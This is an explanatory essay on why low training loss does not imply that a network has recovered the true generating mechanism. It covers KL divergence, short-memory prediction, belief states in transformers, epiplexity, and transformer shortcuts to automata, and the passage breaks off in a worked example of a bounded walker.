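# Low training loss without recovery of the true generating mechanism

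## What does a low training loss establish, and what does it leave open?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Engineers train one to predict sequences by showing it part of a sequence, having it assign a probability to each possible next item, and adjusting the weights to give more probability to the item that actually came next. Language models learn this way from text, and the same method works on lists of chess moves or the successive positions of a planet. The training loss is the network's average penalty for giving low probability to the items that came next in its training examples.

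The generating process is whatever produces the data, described as a probability distribution over observations. The generating mechanism is the set of states, variables and steps by which the process produces them. For chess games, the mechanism is the rules and the players' plans, and for a planet's motion, it is gravity acting on the planet. A low loss is evidence that a network's predictions are close to the generating process, but it is much weaker evidence that the network works anything like the generating mechanism.

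### Log loss and its floor

The usual penalty is the log loss. If the network gave probability q to the actual outcome, the loss is −ln q. This is 0 when q is 1, ln 2 (about 0.693) when q is one half, and about 4.6 when q is one in a hundred. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Developers of language models often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average log loss and carries the same information.

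Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure for AI developers to use when they set safety standards. Pachocki argues that most of what makes modern AI capable comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the loss curve of a rival developer, Anthropic. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it describes only the raw model, before the later training that teaches it to write code or act as an assistant.

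What the number measures follows from a short derivation. Suppose the generating process produces observation x with probability p(x) and the model gives it probability q(x). The expected loss, meaning the average over endless fresh data, is

L = Σ p(x) · (−ln q(x)).

Adding and subtracting ln p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

L = Σ p(x) · (−ln p(x)) + Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

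The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. No model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Excess loss, the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest achievable loss, therefore equals the KL divergence.

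A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.325 nats per toss. A model that gives heads a probability of 50% has an expected loss of 0.693, which is 0.368 above the entropy. A model that gives heads 90% has an expected loss of 0.325, the lowest possible. For sequences, the same calculation applies to each next symbol given the symbols before it, averaged over the contexts that the process produces. A model that reaches the minimum loss therefore matches the process's probabilities on every input that occurs.

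For natural text, though, nobody knows the entropy, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four openly available language models changes as they see more of a text. The average loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, and on ordinary web text it was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, it did seem to approach a plateau. So we can tell which of two language models has the lower loss, but not how much of either loss is excess. To measure excess loss exactly, experimenters need data from a process they have written themselves.

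### From the training set to inputs that never occur

The derivation concerns expected loss, but training loss is an average over a finite sample. A network with enough weights can memorise its sample and push the training loss below the entropy while predicting new data badly. Researchers therefore usually measure loss on data kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), for instance, analyses the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed held-out set of the company's own code. Held-out loss estimates expected loss on-distribution, meaning on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the held-out data, so these measurements estimate the models' expected loss only on OpenAI's code.

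The held-out loss may also be as low as it can go. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this the "saturation regime" and argue that large language models often operate close to it. Many different models can reach the same minimum, because a model's behavior on inputs with probability zero doesn't affect its expected loss.

Researchers trained a transformer, the network design behind current language models, on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules describe these strings: the counts of a and b match, and no a ever follows a b. A prompt like abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training data, but a model can still complete it with matching counts. The transformer did so for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra signal about these prompts, which was helpful for one model and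 deliberately misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their scores on matching the counts were far apart. The loss therefore cannot account for the 43.7%, which comes from inductive bias, a learner's tendency to learn some functions rather than others when the data allow both.

Real inputs seldom have a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities do nearly as much damage. Suppose a process has a hidden state that matters for only one token in 1,000 (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts at each step). On that token, a model that tracks the state is certain of the answer, and correctly so. A model that ignores the state faces an even coin flip. Everywhere else the two agree. Ignoring the state costs

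0.001 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0007 nats per token.

If the average loss is 2 nats per token, the difference in loss is about 0.035% of that, which is easy to miss among other small differences between models. Yet the second model does no better than chance on the only tokens where the state matters.

Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, made a similar estimate for pronouns. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random after a person's name scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than a model that always gets it right, although any reader would notice the mistake. Branwen argued that the last fractions of a bit are therefore the most valuable, since removing them takes the most understanding. The estimate also implies that a model can have an excellent loss without removing them.

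Reizinger and colleagues prove a general version for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution that has this ability and change only the favoured answer after certain long prompts made of examples. Longer prompts of this kind are rarer, so choosing long enough ones makes the altered distribution arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence, even though it gives the wrong answer on those prompts. The proof shows that a model can be near-perfect by this measure and still lack the ability. It is not evidence that training tends to find such models, and in practice trained language models do learn in context.

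### Same behaviour, different computation

Two systems that give the same answer to every input may still compute it differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) illustrates this with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p, as with hours on a clock. One system stores a separate answer for each of the p² possible pairs, while the other applies a single rule to all of them. Their predictions and confidence are identical, but altering one stored answer changes only that answer, while altering the rule changes answers across all the inputs.

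Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small internal changes can alter the predictions. The table allows p²(p − 1) of them and the shared rule only p − 1, so for p = 5 the counts are 100 and 4. The count depends on which changes are permitted, and choosing them requires evidence from inside the system. Lžičař measured the predicted counts in trained networks that got every sum right, but networks with random weights had the same counts before any training, so the count doesn't show what a network has learned.

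Even a near-perfect fit leaves open which internal vectors a network uses to compute its answer. For a broad class of models that includes language models, if two models give identical probabilities on every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the available space, then the vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, in effect a change of coordinates. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only close. They construct pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while each model's internal vectors stay fixed, with no linear map between the two sets. In practice, according to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), independently trained models almost never match exactly, even on the same data. The exact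 theorem also doesn't cover the layers that produced the vectors, so even a perfect match would leave most of the computation undetermined.

### Processes that run in steps, and two kinds of shortcut

To ask whether a network shares a mechanism, one needs a mechanism written down precisely. A simple kind is the semiautomaton: a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current input symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the rule as

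qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where q is the state, σ the input symbol and δ the transition rule. A walker on a grid fits this description, and so does a Rubik's Cube. The smallest interesting case is the parity counter. It has two states, even and odd; a 1 flips the state and a 0 leaves it alone. Starting from even, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 takes it through odd, odd, even, odd. A network simulates the semiautomaton if it outputs this list of states correctly for every input of a given length.

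The obvious way to compute a semiautomaton's states is to update the state once per symbol, as a recurrent network does. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the input has symbols, so it cannot use one layer per update. For parity, it can instead add up all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a computational shortcut outputs the semiautomaton's states in far fewer sequential steps than the input has symbols. A complete shortcut gives the right answer every time.

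In most writing about machine learning, a "shortcut" is a statistical shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution and fails when the distribution changes. For example, a spam filter that has learned only to look for the word "lottery" uses a statistical shortcut, even though it doesn't save any steps.

The two can coincide in one network, as parity shows. A network that computes parity by counting 1s must also learn which totals are even. In a string of 100 fair coin flips, the total nearly always falls between 35 and 65, so a network trained on such strings almost never sees a total of 12. Liu and colleagues found that transformers with near-perfect parity scores on familiar data lost accuracy as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and traced the errors to rare totals. Recurrent networks stayed at 100% accuracy. The generating mechanism doesn't use the count, and the transformers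 were reliable only for counts they had seen enough of in training. The researchers describe this as a computational shortcut that the transformers had only partly learned.

### Variables that nobody observes

The parity experiments supply the correct state at every position during training, but most data have no such labels. For example, a household electricity meter records one number every half hour. The readings depend on how many adults and how many children are at home, but the meter records neither. These quantities are latent variables, which are parts of the generating mechanism that nobody observes directly. A latent-variable model describes the data in two stages. The latent variables take their values first, and the observations then follow with probabilities that depend on those values.

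A network trained to predict the next reading might infer who is at home, but it might also do nearly as well by predicting the average of the last few readings. More than one set of hidden causes may also fit the same readings perfectly. Latent variables are identifiable when the distribution of the observed data determines them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as relabelling, and whether it does must be argued separately in each case.

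Scheibner and colleagues found that loss on English text kept falling as context grew, but this alone does not establish why. Characters thousands of positions apart could constrain one another directly. Or one latent variable, something like the subject or style, could govern the whole text, and a reader could estimate it better with more text. Scheibner and colleagues note that the second explanation requires the text to be very predictable once the variable is known, at less than half a bit per character.

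### Four senses of recovering the mechanism

"The network has recovered the mechanism" can therefore mean at least four things, and people who disagree about a result may mean different ones.

| What the network shares with the generating process | What that requires | A network that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The same outputs on every possible input | Correct answers or probabilities everywhere, including on inputs that never occur in training | A parity network that fails when 1s are rare |
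| The same states | Internal activity that separates the situations the process separates and treats as one those it treats as one | A parity network that holds only the running count, and so keeps two 1s and four 1s apart |
| The same latent variables | The hidden quantities themselves, up to relabelling, and not some mixture of them | A meter model that stores the total number of people at home and the difference between adults and children |
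| The same sequence of steps | The process's own updates, in the same order | A parity network that adds up all the 1s at once |

Loss at the entropy floor guarantees none of the four. It guarantees only that the model's probabilities are correct on inputs that occur, and even the first row requires more than that.

A network may also get one of these right without the others. A table listing the parity of every string of 20 symbols, about a million entries, gives the right output for every input of that length but performs no updates. The meter model with its total and difference represents the household's state exactly, since those two numbers determine how many adults and children there are, but it divides that state into different variables. Conversely, a recurrent network could have the parity counter's states and steps, flipping its internal bit correctly at every 1, and still give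 the wrong outputs because of a fault in its last layer.

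## Does good prediction require the true mechanism?

In general, good prediction does not require the true mechanism. A predictor can get close to the lowest possible loss by storing only the last few observations, whatever process produced them. In other cases, a good predictor needs more than the mechanism, because it has to make inferences that are not part of the generating process.

### How far a short memory goes

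*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that even when a sequence depends on its distant past, predicting it well on average doesn't require a long memory or a model of whatever links past and future. The result depends on the mutual information I between past and future, which is the number of bits by which knowing the entire past reduces the entropy of the entire future. The best predictor that uses only the latest ℓ observations has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ bits per observation, so a window of I/ε observations brings the excess loss down to ε.

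This best predictor is a table, called a Markov model of order ℓ, that lists the probabilities of the next observation for every possible run of ℓ observations. When the table does much worse than an ideal predictor with unlimited memory, the observation that then arrives must carry information about the distant past, and that observation is now inside the window. The distant past contains only I bits of information about future observations, so the table cannot keep doing much worse.

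For a process whose statistics do not change over time, the proof takes four steps.

1. Cut the sequence at time 0. Call everything before the cut the past, and the observations after it X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. The chain rule for mutual information splits I into the information that the past gives about X₀, plus what it gives about X₁ once X₀ is known, and so on. No term is negative, so the first ℓ terms add up to at most I:

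   I ≥ Σ I(past; Xₜ | X₀, …, Xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 0, …, ℓ − 1.

2. Each term is an excess loss. It equals the expected KL divergence between the ideal predictor's probabilities for Xₜ and those of a predictor that uses only the observations since the cut.

3. The window predictor does at least as well as that second predictor, because its window covers every observation since the cut and some earlier ones. Its excess loss δ is therefore no larger than any of the ℓ terms.

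4. Adding up the terms gives I ≥ ℓδ, so δ ≤ I/ℓ.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) gives a concrete example of the bound. The model is always in one of n hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state. An observer sees only the symbols. The past can affect the future only through the current state, and which of the n states it is carries at most log₂ n bits, so I ≤ log₂ n.

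An HMM with 1,024 states therefore has at most 10 bits of mutual information between past and future observations. For an excess loss of 0.1 bits per observation, a window of 10/0.1 = 100 observations is enough, even if an event at the start affects everything afterwards. Sharan and colleagues give the example of an HMM that steps around a ring of states and repeats a fixed binary sequence. With 1,024 states, the mechanism is a counter that runs to 1,024. If the sequence is chosen so that every run of ten symbols occurs exactly once per cycle, the last ten symbols determine the position on the ring, and a table with 1,024 entries predicts perfectly without counting.

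An average excess of 0.1 bits can be harmful. The predictor may be slightly inaccurate everywhere, or it may match an ideal predictor on nine observations in ten and guess by coin flip on the rest, where the ideal predictor is certain. Sharan and colleagues read the theorem partly as a criticism of measuring average error. No short passage of a story contains its main message, yet a predictor limited to short passages can still have a low average error. They suggest scoring models only at chosen steps, or giving more weight to uncommon observations, but add that similar theorems may hold for such measures too.

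In general, the window cannot be much shorter. Suppose a process emits 90 random bits, repeats the first ten of them, and starts again. Predicting a repeated bit requires looking back 90 places. With any shorter window, a predictor can only guess the ten repeated bits in every 100, which adds an average of 0.1 bits of loss per observation. Past and future share 9 bits of information on average over the cycle, so the theorem also gives a window of 90 for that loss. Sharan and colleagues similarly proved that, for large n, some HMMs with n states require a window proportional to (log n)/ε.

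The table's weakness is the amount of data it needs. With two symbols, a window of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible contents, and the guarantee for learning the table from one long sequence requires a length that grows exponentially with the window. An HMM with 1,024 states and two symbols has only about a million parameters, and in principle the number of observations needed to predict it well grows in line with the number of parameters. If a network reaches a low loss after far fewer observations than the table needs, it must be using some regularity that the table does not, but that regularity need not be the HMM's own mechanism.

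A practical algorithm can't always exploit one either. Sharan and colleagues construct HMMs for which any algorithm that runs in polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) needs about as much data as the table. The proof relies on a conjecture that no such algorithm can distinguish a list of random constraints on yes-or-no variables from a list built around a secret solution, unless the list is very long. The HMMs emit random symbols that stand for the variables in a constraint, followed by bits that depend on the secret solution, so an algorithm that predicted those bits well could tell the two kinds of list apart. For sequences with few distinct symbols, the proof instead assumes that learning a parity function from noisy examples is hard.

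### Equal loss, different behaviour

The window table has a small excess loss, but even an excess loss of zero does not fully determine a model's behaviour. The three cases that Reizinger and colleagues discuss differ in whether the models match exactly or only approximately.

Two models can match the data distribution exactly and still differ in rule extrapolation, which means following one rule after a prompt has broken another. For example, the prompt abaa never occurs in data made up of strings like aabb. Given this prompt, one model can add bb to make the counts of a and b equal while another stops at once, and both can have a KL divergence of exactly zero. The three transformers that reached the same test loss but differed widely in matching the counts are an example in trained models.

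In-context learning is an approximate case. If every sequence has nonzero probability, two models with a KL divergence of exactly zero must agree on every prompt, so they can disagree only when the divergence is at least slightly above zero. Reizinger and colleagues construct an altered distribution whose divergence from the original is slightly above zero, and which gives wrong answers only after certain long prompts.

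Two models that agree on every input can still learn differently during fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, because different weights can produce the same function. For example, in the model y = w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give y = x. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product w₁w₂ in proportion to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model changes about 50 times as fast on the same new data.

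Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment with transformers in which researchers embedded a small network in a larger one without changing its outputs. Ordinary training of the larger network favoured a different solution with the same pretraining loss, and the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. Networks with equal loss can still give different outputs, so this experiment isolates the effect of the weights less cleanly than the small example does.

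### When prediction takes more memory than generation

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, shows that a predictor can need more than the complete generating mechanism.

If each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the previous one with probability 0.55, an ideal predictor has to store the previous symbol. This takes one bit of memory because 0 and 1 are equally common.

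A generator can use less memory. Before each step, it can choose at random either to copy the last symbol (probability 0.1) or to toss a fair coin (probability 0.9). The symbol then changes with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, as required. Once the coin toss is chosen, the generator no longer needs to store the last symbol. It spends 90% of the time in a "toss" state, 5% in an "emit 0" state and 5% in an "emit 1" state, and the entropy of these states is about 0.57 bits. The predictor must always store the last symbol because the symbols so far don't reveal the generator's choice.

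Wolfgang Löhr proposed this three-state generator, but Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) showed in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* that it isn't the smallest. They derived the minimal generator for every process of this kind. It has only two states and stores less information than Löhr's. The ideal predictor also has two states, so size here means the average amount of information in memory.

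Ruebeck and colleagues found the largest gap between predictor and generator when the sequence is almost pure noise, which is also when memory reduces the loss least. In the example, a predictor with no memory, which always predicts 50%, has an excess loss of only 0.007 bits per symbol, so storing the bit that perfect prediction requires barely reduces the loss.

The gap can also be infinite. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) describe an HMM with two states and two symbols whose ideal predictor must distinguish infinitely many degrees of confidence about which state the HMM is in. Plotted on a line from certainty about one state to certainty about the other, these degrees of confidence form a Cantor set, the fractal that remains after repeatedly removing the middle of every interval. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that such infinite sets are the normal case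 for HMMs.

### Belief states

The quantity that an ideal predictor tracks is called the belief state: the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the HMM, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief state is

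η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the update with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If a 1 arrives, either a 1 was due (probability 1/3) or the random bit came up 1 (probability 1/6), so the probability is now 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 is due. If a 0 then arrives, the same calculation leaves two equally likely possibilities, that a 0 is due or that a 1 is due.

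The observer now expects a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, just as a newcomer would. But if the next symbol is a 0, the observer who has seen 1, 0 becomes certain that a 1 follows, while the newcomer gives it a probability of only 2/3. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish some histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, although trained networks may merge states that allow the same next tokens. An ideal predictor doesn't need to distinguish histories with the same belief state, because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows, they give the same probabilities for the whole future.

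Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers contain belief states after training only on next-symbol prediction. They trained small transformers on the output of HMMs with three to five states, then fitted a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. For one three-state HMM, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal, and a linear probe recovered it from the network's final layer. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal did not appear.

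In that process, however, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state, so the result doesn't distinguish which of the two the network represents. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It can separate the two possibilities because many of its 36 belief states have identical next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The probe succeeded only with activations from all layers together.

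These networks learned more than next-symbol probabilities, but what they learned does not identify the generating mechanism. Infinitely many HMMs can produce the same process, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent belief states over a minimal HMM, whichever one generated the data. Perfect prediction also doesn't require representing belief states linearly, since another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand to solve the 36-state task perfectly without doing so. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks compute the update rule.

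In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ready-made open language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 HMMs. They designed most of the HMMs themselves so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. On four representative HMMs, Qwen3.5-9B ended up as accurate as a table with a window of about 4 to 11 symbols. The researchers stress that a rule could reach that accuracy by looking only at recent symbols, without ever computing a belief state.

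The evidence for belief states came from the models' activations, from which the best linear probes recovered them with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of the activations with the values for a different belief state, the predictions shifted to match it. But next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, and the part of the belief state that determines them could account for the shift. It is unresolved whether the rest affects predictions of later symbols.

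### Why limited computing power can call for more structure

So far the ideal predictor has had unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask what a learner can extract from data when its computation has a limit. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign a probability to X within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

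|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ].

The first term is the length of the program in bits and the second is its expected loss on the data. The length of the program that minimizes their sum is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), which measures how much structure a learner with that much time can usefully extract. The expected loss of that program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures how random the data look to such a learner. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A sequence like 010101 is low in both.

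Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information they learn from the data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. A more rigorous one sums the KL divergences between a teacher network and a student that learns from it. Neither estimate shows what the structure is.

A predictor can need a longer program than the generator does. This can happen in what has been called induction, where the predictor must work backwards to something the generator had from the start. In an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a model must predict the name of the criminal at the end of a murder mystery. The model has to work out the answer from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit.

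Finzi and colleagues' experiment uses Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is 1. They applied the rule four times to random rows of 32 cells, then trained a language model to predict the result from the starting row with its first h cells removed.

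The generating program only has to apply the rule and delete h bits, but the predictor has to allow for all 2ʰ ways of filling in the missing cells, which is 1,024 for 10 cells and about a million for 20. The loss settled at about h bits for the whole row, matching the missing information. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as expected if the model ran every possible completion through the rule and dropped those that conflicted with the output so far. Finzi and colleagues inferred this strategy from the growth in computation and did not look for it inside the network. The estimated epiplexity was higher when h was small but above zero than when no cells were missing.

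Induction does not always require so much computation. In another experiment, the data came from random Markov chains with eight symbols. Each example listed the chain's transition probabilities, except those for h of the symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. A good predictor must use the listed probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The models' final loss matched that of a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the probabilities were missing, so that a model needed both methods. The models learned to estimate probabilities from counts, which the generating program never does.

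Finzi and colleagues describe emergence as another source of extra structure. In the Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and repeating it produces stable blocks and "gliders" that travel across the grid. A learner with enough time can predict a distant future by applying the rule repeatedly, but one with less time can do better by learning the common patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions. That takes a longer program than the rule itself, but each prediction takes less work. A limited learner may therefore need more structure than the generating program contains, because the short program is too slow and stored knowledge has to replace repeated computation.

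Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off with Rule 54, another rule for rows of cells. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, while another wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. They think this model had probably learned the short rule. In this experiment, whether the best predictor used the generating mechanism depended on how much computation was available. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

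Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the generating program, but they have not proved this. They also have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

### Short mechanisms that learners cannot find

Cryptography provides the extreme case. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives a typical output. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, cryptographers can use them to build a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips.

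The seed determines the whole string, so the string's true entropy is at most k bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any predictor limited to polynomial time, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity stays close to a constant. If a 256-bit seed generates a million-bit string, a predictor with unlimited compute would have a total loss of at most 256 bits. A practical predictor's total loss would be close to a million bits, so training it on such data would look the same as training it on noise.

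Rule 30 behaves in much the same way over more steps. When Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the row 48 steps after a complete starting row of 64 cells, the training loss did not fall, even though the starting row and one simple rule fully determine the answer.

Searching for the program directly does not avoid the problem. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that, if one-way functions exist, a fast program of only about √N bits can produce certain N-bit strings for which no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, those program lengths are about 1,000 and 500,000 bits. The result would fail if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve.

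*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates Liu and Pass's theorem that one-way functions exist if and only if it is "mildly hard" on average to compute the length of the shortest fast program for a string. Mildly hard means that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some minimum share of strings, but this share may shrink as the strings get longer. The problem could be mildly hard even if an algorithm were right for all but one in a million strings of 1,000 bits.

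Whether a low loss is evidence against a hardness claim depends on the claim. The security of a pseudorandom generator concerns its typical outputs, so if a network predicted those clearly better than chance, the generator would be insecure. Worst-case hardness means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Those inputs may be so rare that none appear in the training or test data, in which case a low loss on typical samples is not evidence against worst-case hardness.

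A model can have a low loss while failing at a hard step that occurs repeatedly. If one hard bit follows each long run of random bits, guessing it adds almost nothing to the average loss. Sharan and colleagues therefore made their hard HMMs emit many dependent bits after each random block, so that failing to predict them would noticeably raise the average.

Sharan and colleagues' constructions depend on parity functions, where changing a single relevant bit reverses the answer. They suggest that sequences that remain predictable when noise corrupts some observations may be easier to learn, but they have not proved it.

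## How can a shallow network compute what a step-by-step process computes?

A transformer usually has too few layers to update a semiautomaton's state one symbol at a time. It can still output every state correctly by computing the effects of many symbols in parallel and then combining them. Liu and colleagues proved how few layers this takes for different kinds of semiautomaton, then trained transformers to see whether they learn such solutions.

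Liu and colleagues' definition of a shortcut requires only that depth grow more slowly than the input length T, and it allows a separate network for each length. A network could meet this definition by storing the answer to every input, but for 100-bit inputs it would need about 10³⁰ entries. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for shortcuts whose width, the number of values a layer computes in parallel, grows no faster than a fixed power of T.

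In each layer of a transformer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. A small feedforward network then processes the result at each position separately. The attention weights can fall almost entirely on one position or spread evenly over all of them, and the proofs use both patterns.

### Combining moves before knowing the state

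Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups, in positions 1, 2 and 3. The symbol *a* swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and *b* swaps those in positions 2 and 3. Three digits describe each symbol's effect by giving the ball's new position if it started in position 1, 2 or 3, in that order. The digits are 213 for *a* and 132 for *b*.

If the ball starts in position 1 and the sequence is a, b, a, b, a, a, b, a, updating the state one symbol at a time moves the ball through positions 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3. This takes eight sequential steps.

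The alternative is to combine neighbouring symbols first. For a followed by b, a ball in position 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, and a ball in position 2 goes to 1 and stays there. A ball in position 3 stays and then goes to 2, so the pair has the digits 312. The same operation then combines pairs into fours, and fours into the whole sequence.

| Symbols covered | Combined moves |
|---|---|
| 1 each | 213, 132, 213, 132, 213, 213, 132, 213 |
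| 2 each | 312, 312, 123, 231 |
| 4 each | 231, 231 |
| All 8 | 312 |

The first digit of the last entry is 3, so a ball that starts in position 1 ends in position 3, as before. This took three rounds instead of eight steps. A sequence of 100 symbols needs seven rounds, and a million symbols need 20.

The task also requires the state at every earlier position. In the first round, each position combines its own move with the one before it. In the second round, it combines its entry with the one two places back, in the third with the one four places back, and the distance keeps doubling. After three rounds, the entry at position 6 covers the first six symbols. One transformer layer can carry out a round. One part of the attention fetches the position's own entry, another fetches the earlier entry, and the feedforward network combines them.

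This proves Theorem 1, that a transformer with about log₂ T layers can simulate any semiautomaton on a sequence of T symbols. The transformer's width depends on the number of states but not on T.

Such a network gives the right output on every input of length T without following the process's steps. To find where the ball is after the eighth swap, it combines the effect of swaps 1 to 4 with the effect of swaps 5 to 8. It never uses the ball's position after the seventh swap, which is all the generating mechanism needs from the earlier swaps.

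### Counters and memories

Some processes need even fewer than log₂ T layers. One layer can find parity by counting the 1s. Evenly spread attention computes the average of the bits, and the feedforward network converts that average into a count and looks up the answer. The same method works for any modular counter, which adds up its inputs and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number.

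One layer is also enough for a memory unit, whose state is the last value written to it. Each input either writes a new value or leaves the old one unchanged, so attention only has to find the position of the most recent write.

These two cases are much more useful than they look because, as Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965, any finite automaton breaks down into simple parts that either permute their states or reset them. The parts form a cascade, in which each one receives the original input and the states of the parts before it (Zimmermann, 2020, *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*). Liu and colleagues compare this decomposition with factorising a whole number into primes.

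Their example is a car on a circular track with two inputs, "advance", which moves it one position in the direction it is facing, and "reverse", which turns it around. Say the track has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and the car starts at 0 facing forwards. The inputs are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance. Counting the advances gives the wrong answer because the direction of each one depends on the reversals before it. A parity counter for the reversals tracks which way the car is facing, which turns the four advances into +1, +1, −1 and +1. A second counter adds these up, modulo 8, and puts the car at position 2. The second counter needs the first one's output, but each processes the whole sequence at once, so the depth stays the same however long the sequence is.

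Theorem 2 covers every semiautomaton that can be built in this way from counters and memory units. Liu and colleagues call these semiautomata solvable, a term from group theory. Combining a semiautomaton's moves in every possible order produces a set of maps from states to states, called its transformation semigroup. If every map in the set can be undone, the set is a group. A group is solvable if it can be broken down in stages into counters with a prime number of states. Shuffling three or four cups gives a solvable group.

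For a solvable semiautomaton with n states, Theorem 2 guarantees a transformer with depth at most on the order of n² log n, regardless of input length. The bound on its width, however, contains a term of roughly n raised to the power 2ⁿ, which is already about 10²² for five states. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the decomposition. It proves that shallow solutions exist but leaves open whether training would reach one.

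### A walker between two walls

A bounded line of cells has an even shallower solution. The inputs are "left" and "right", and a move into a wall has no effect. (Other researchers later reused this setting to test learned world models.) Adding up the moves is not enough, because the sum includes moves that a wall blocked. Here a walker starts in cell 0 of a line whose cells are numbered 0 to 3:

| Move | R | R | L | R | R | R | L | L |
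|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cell | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
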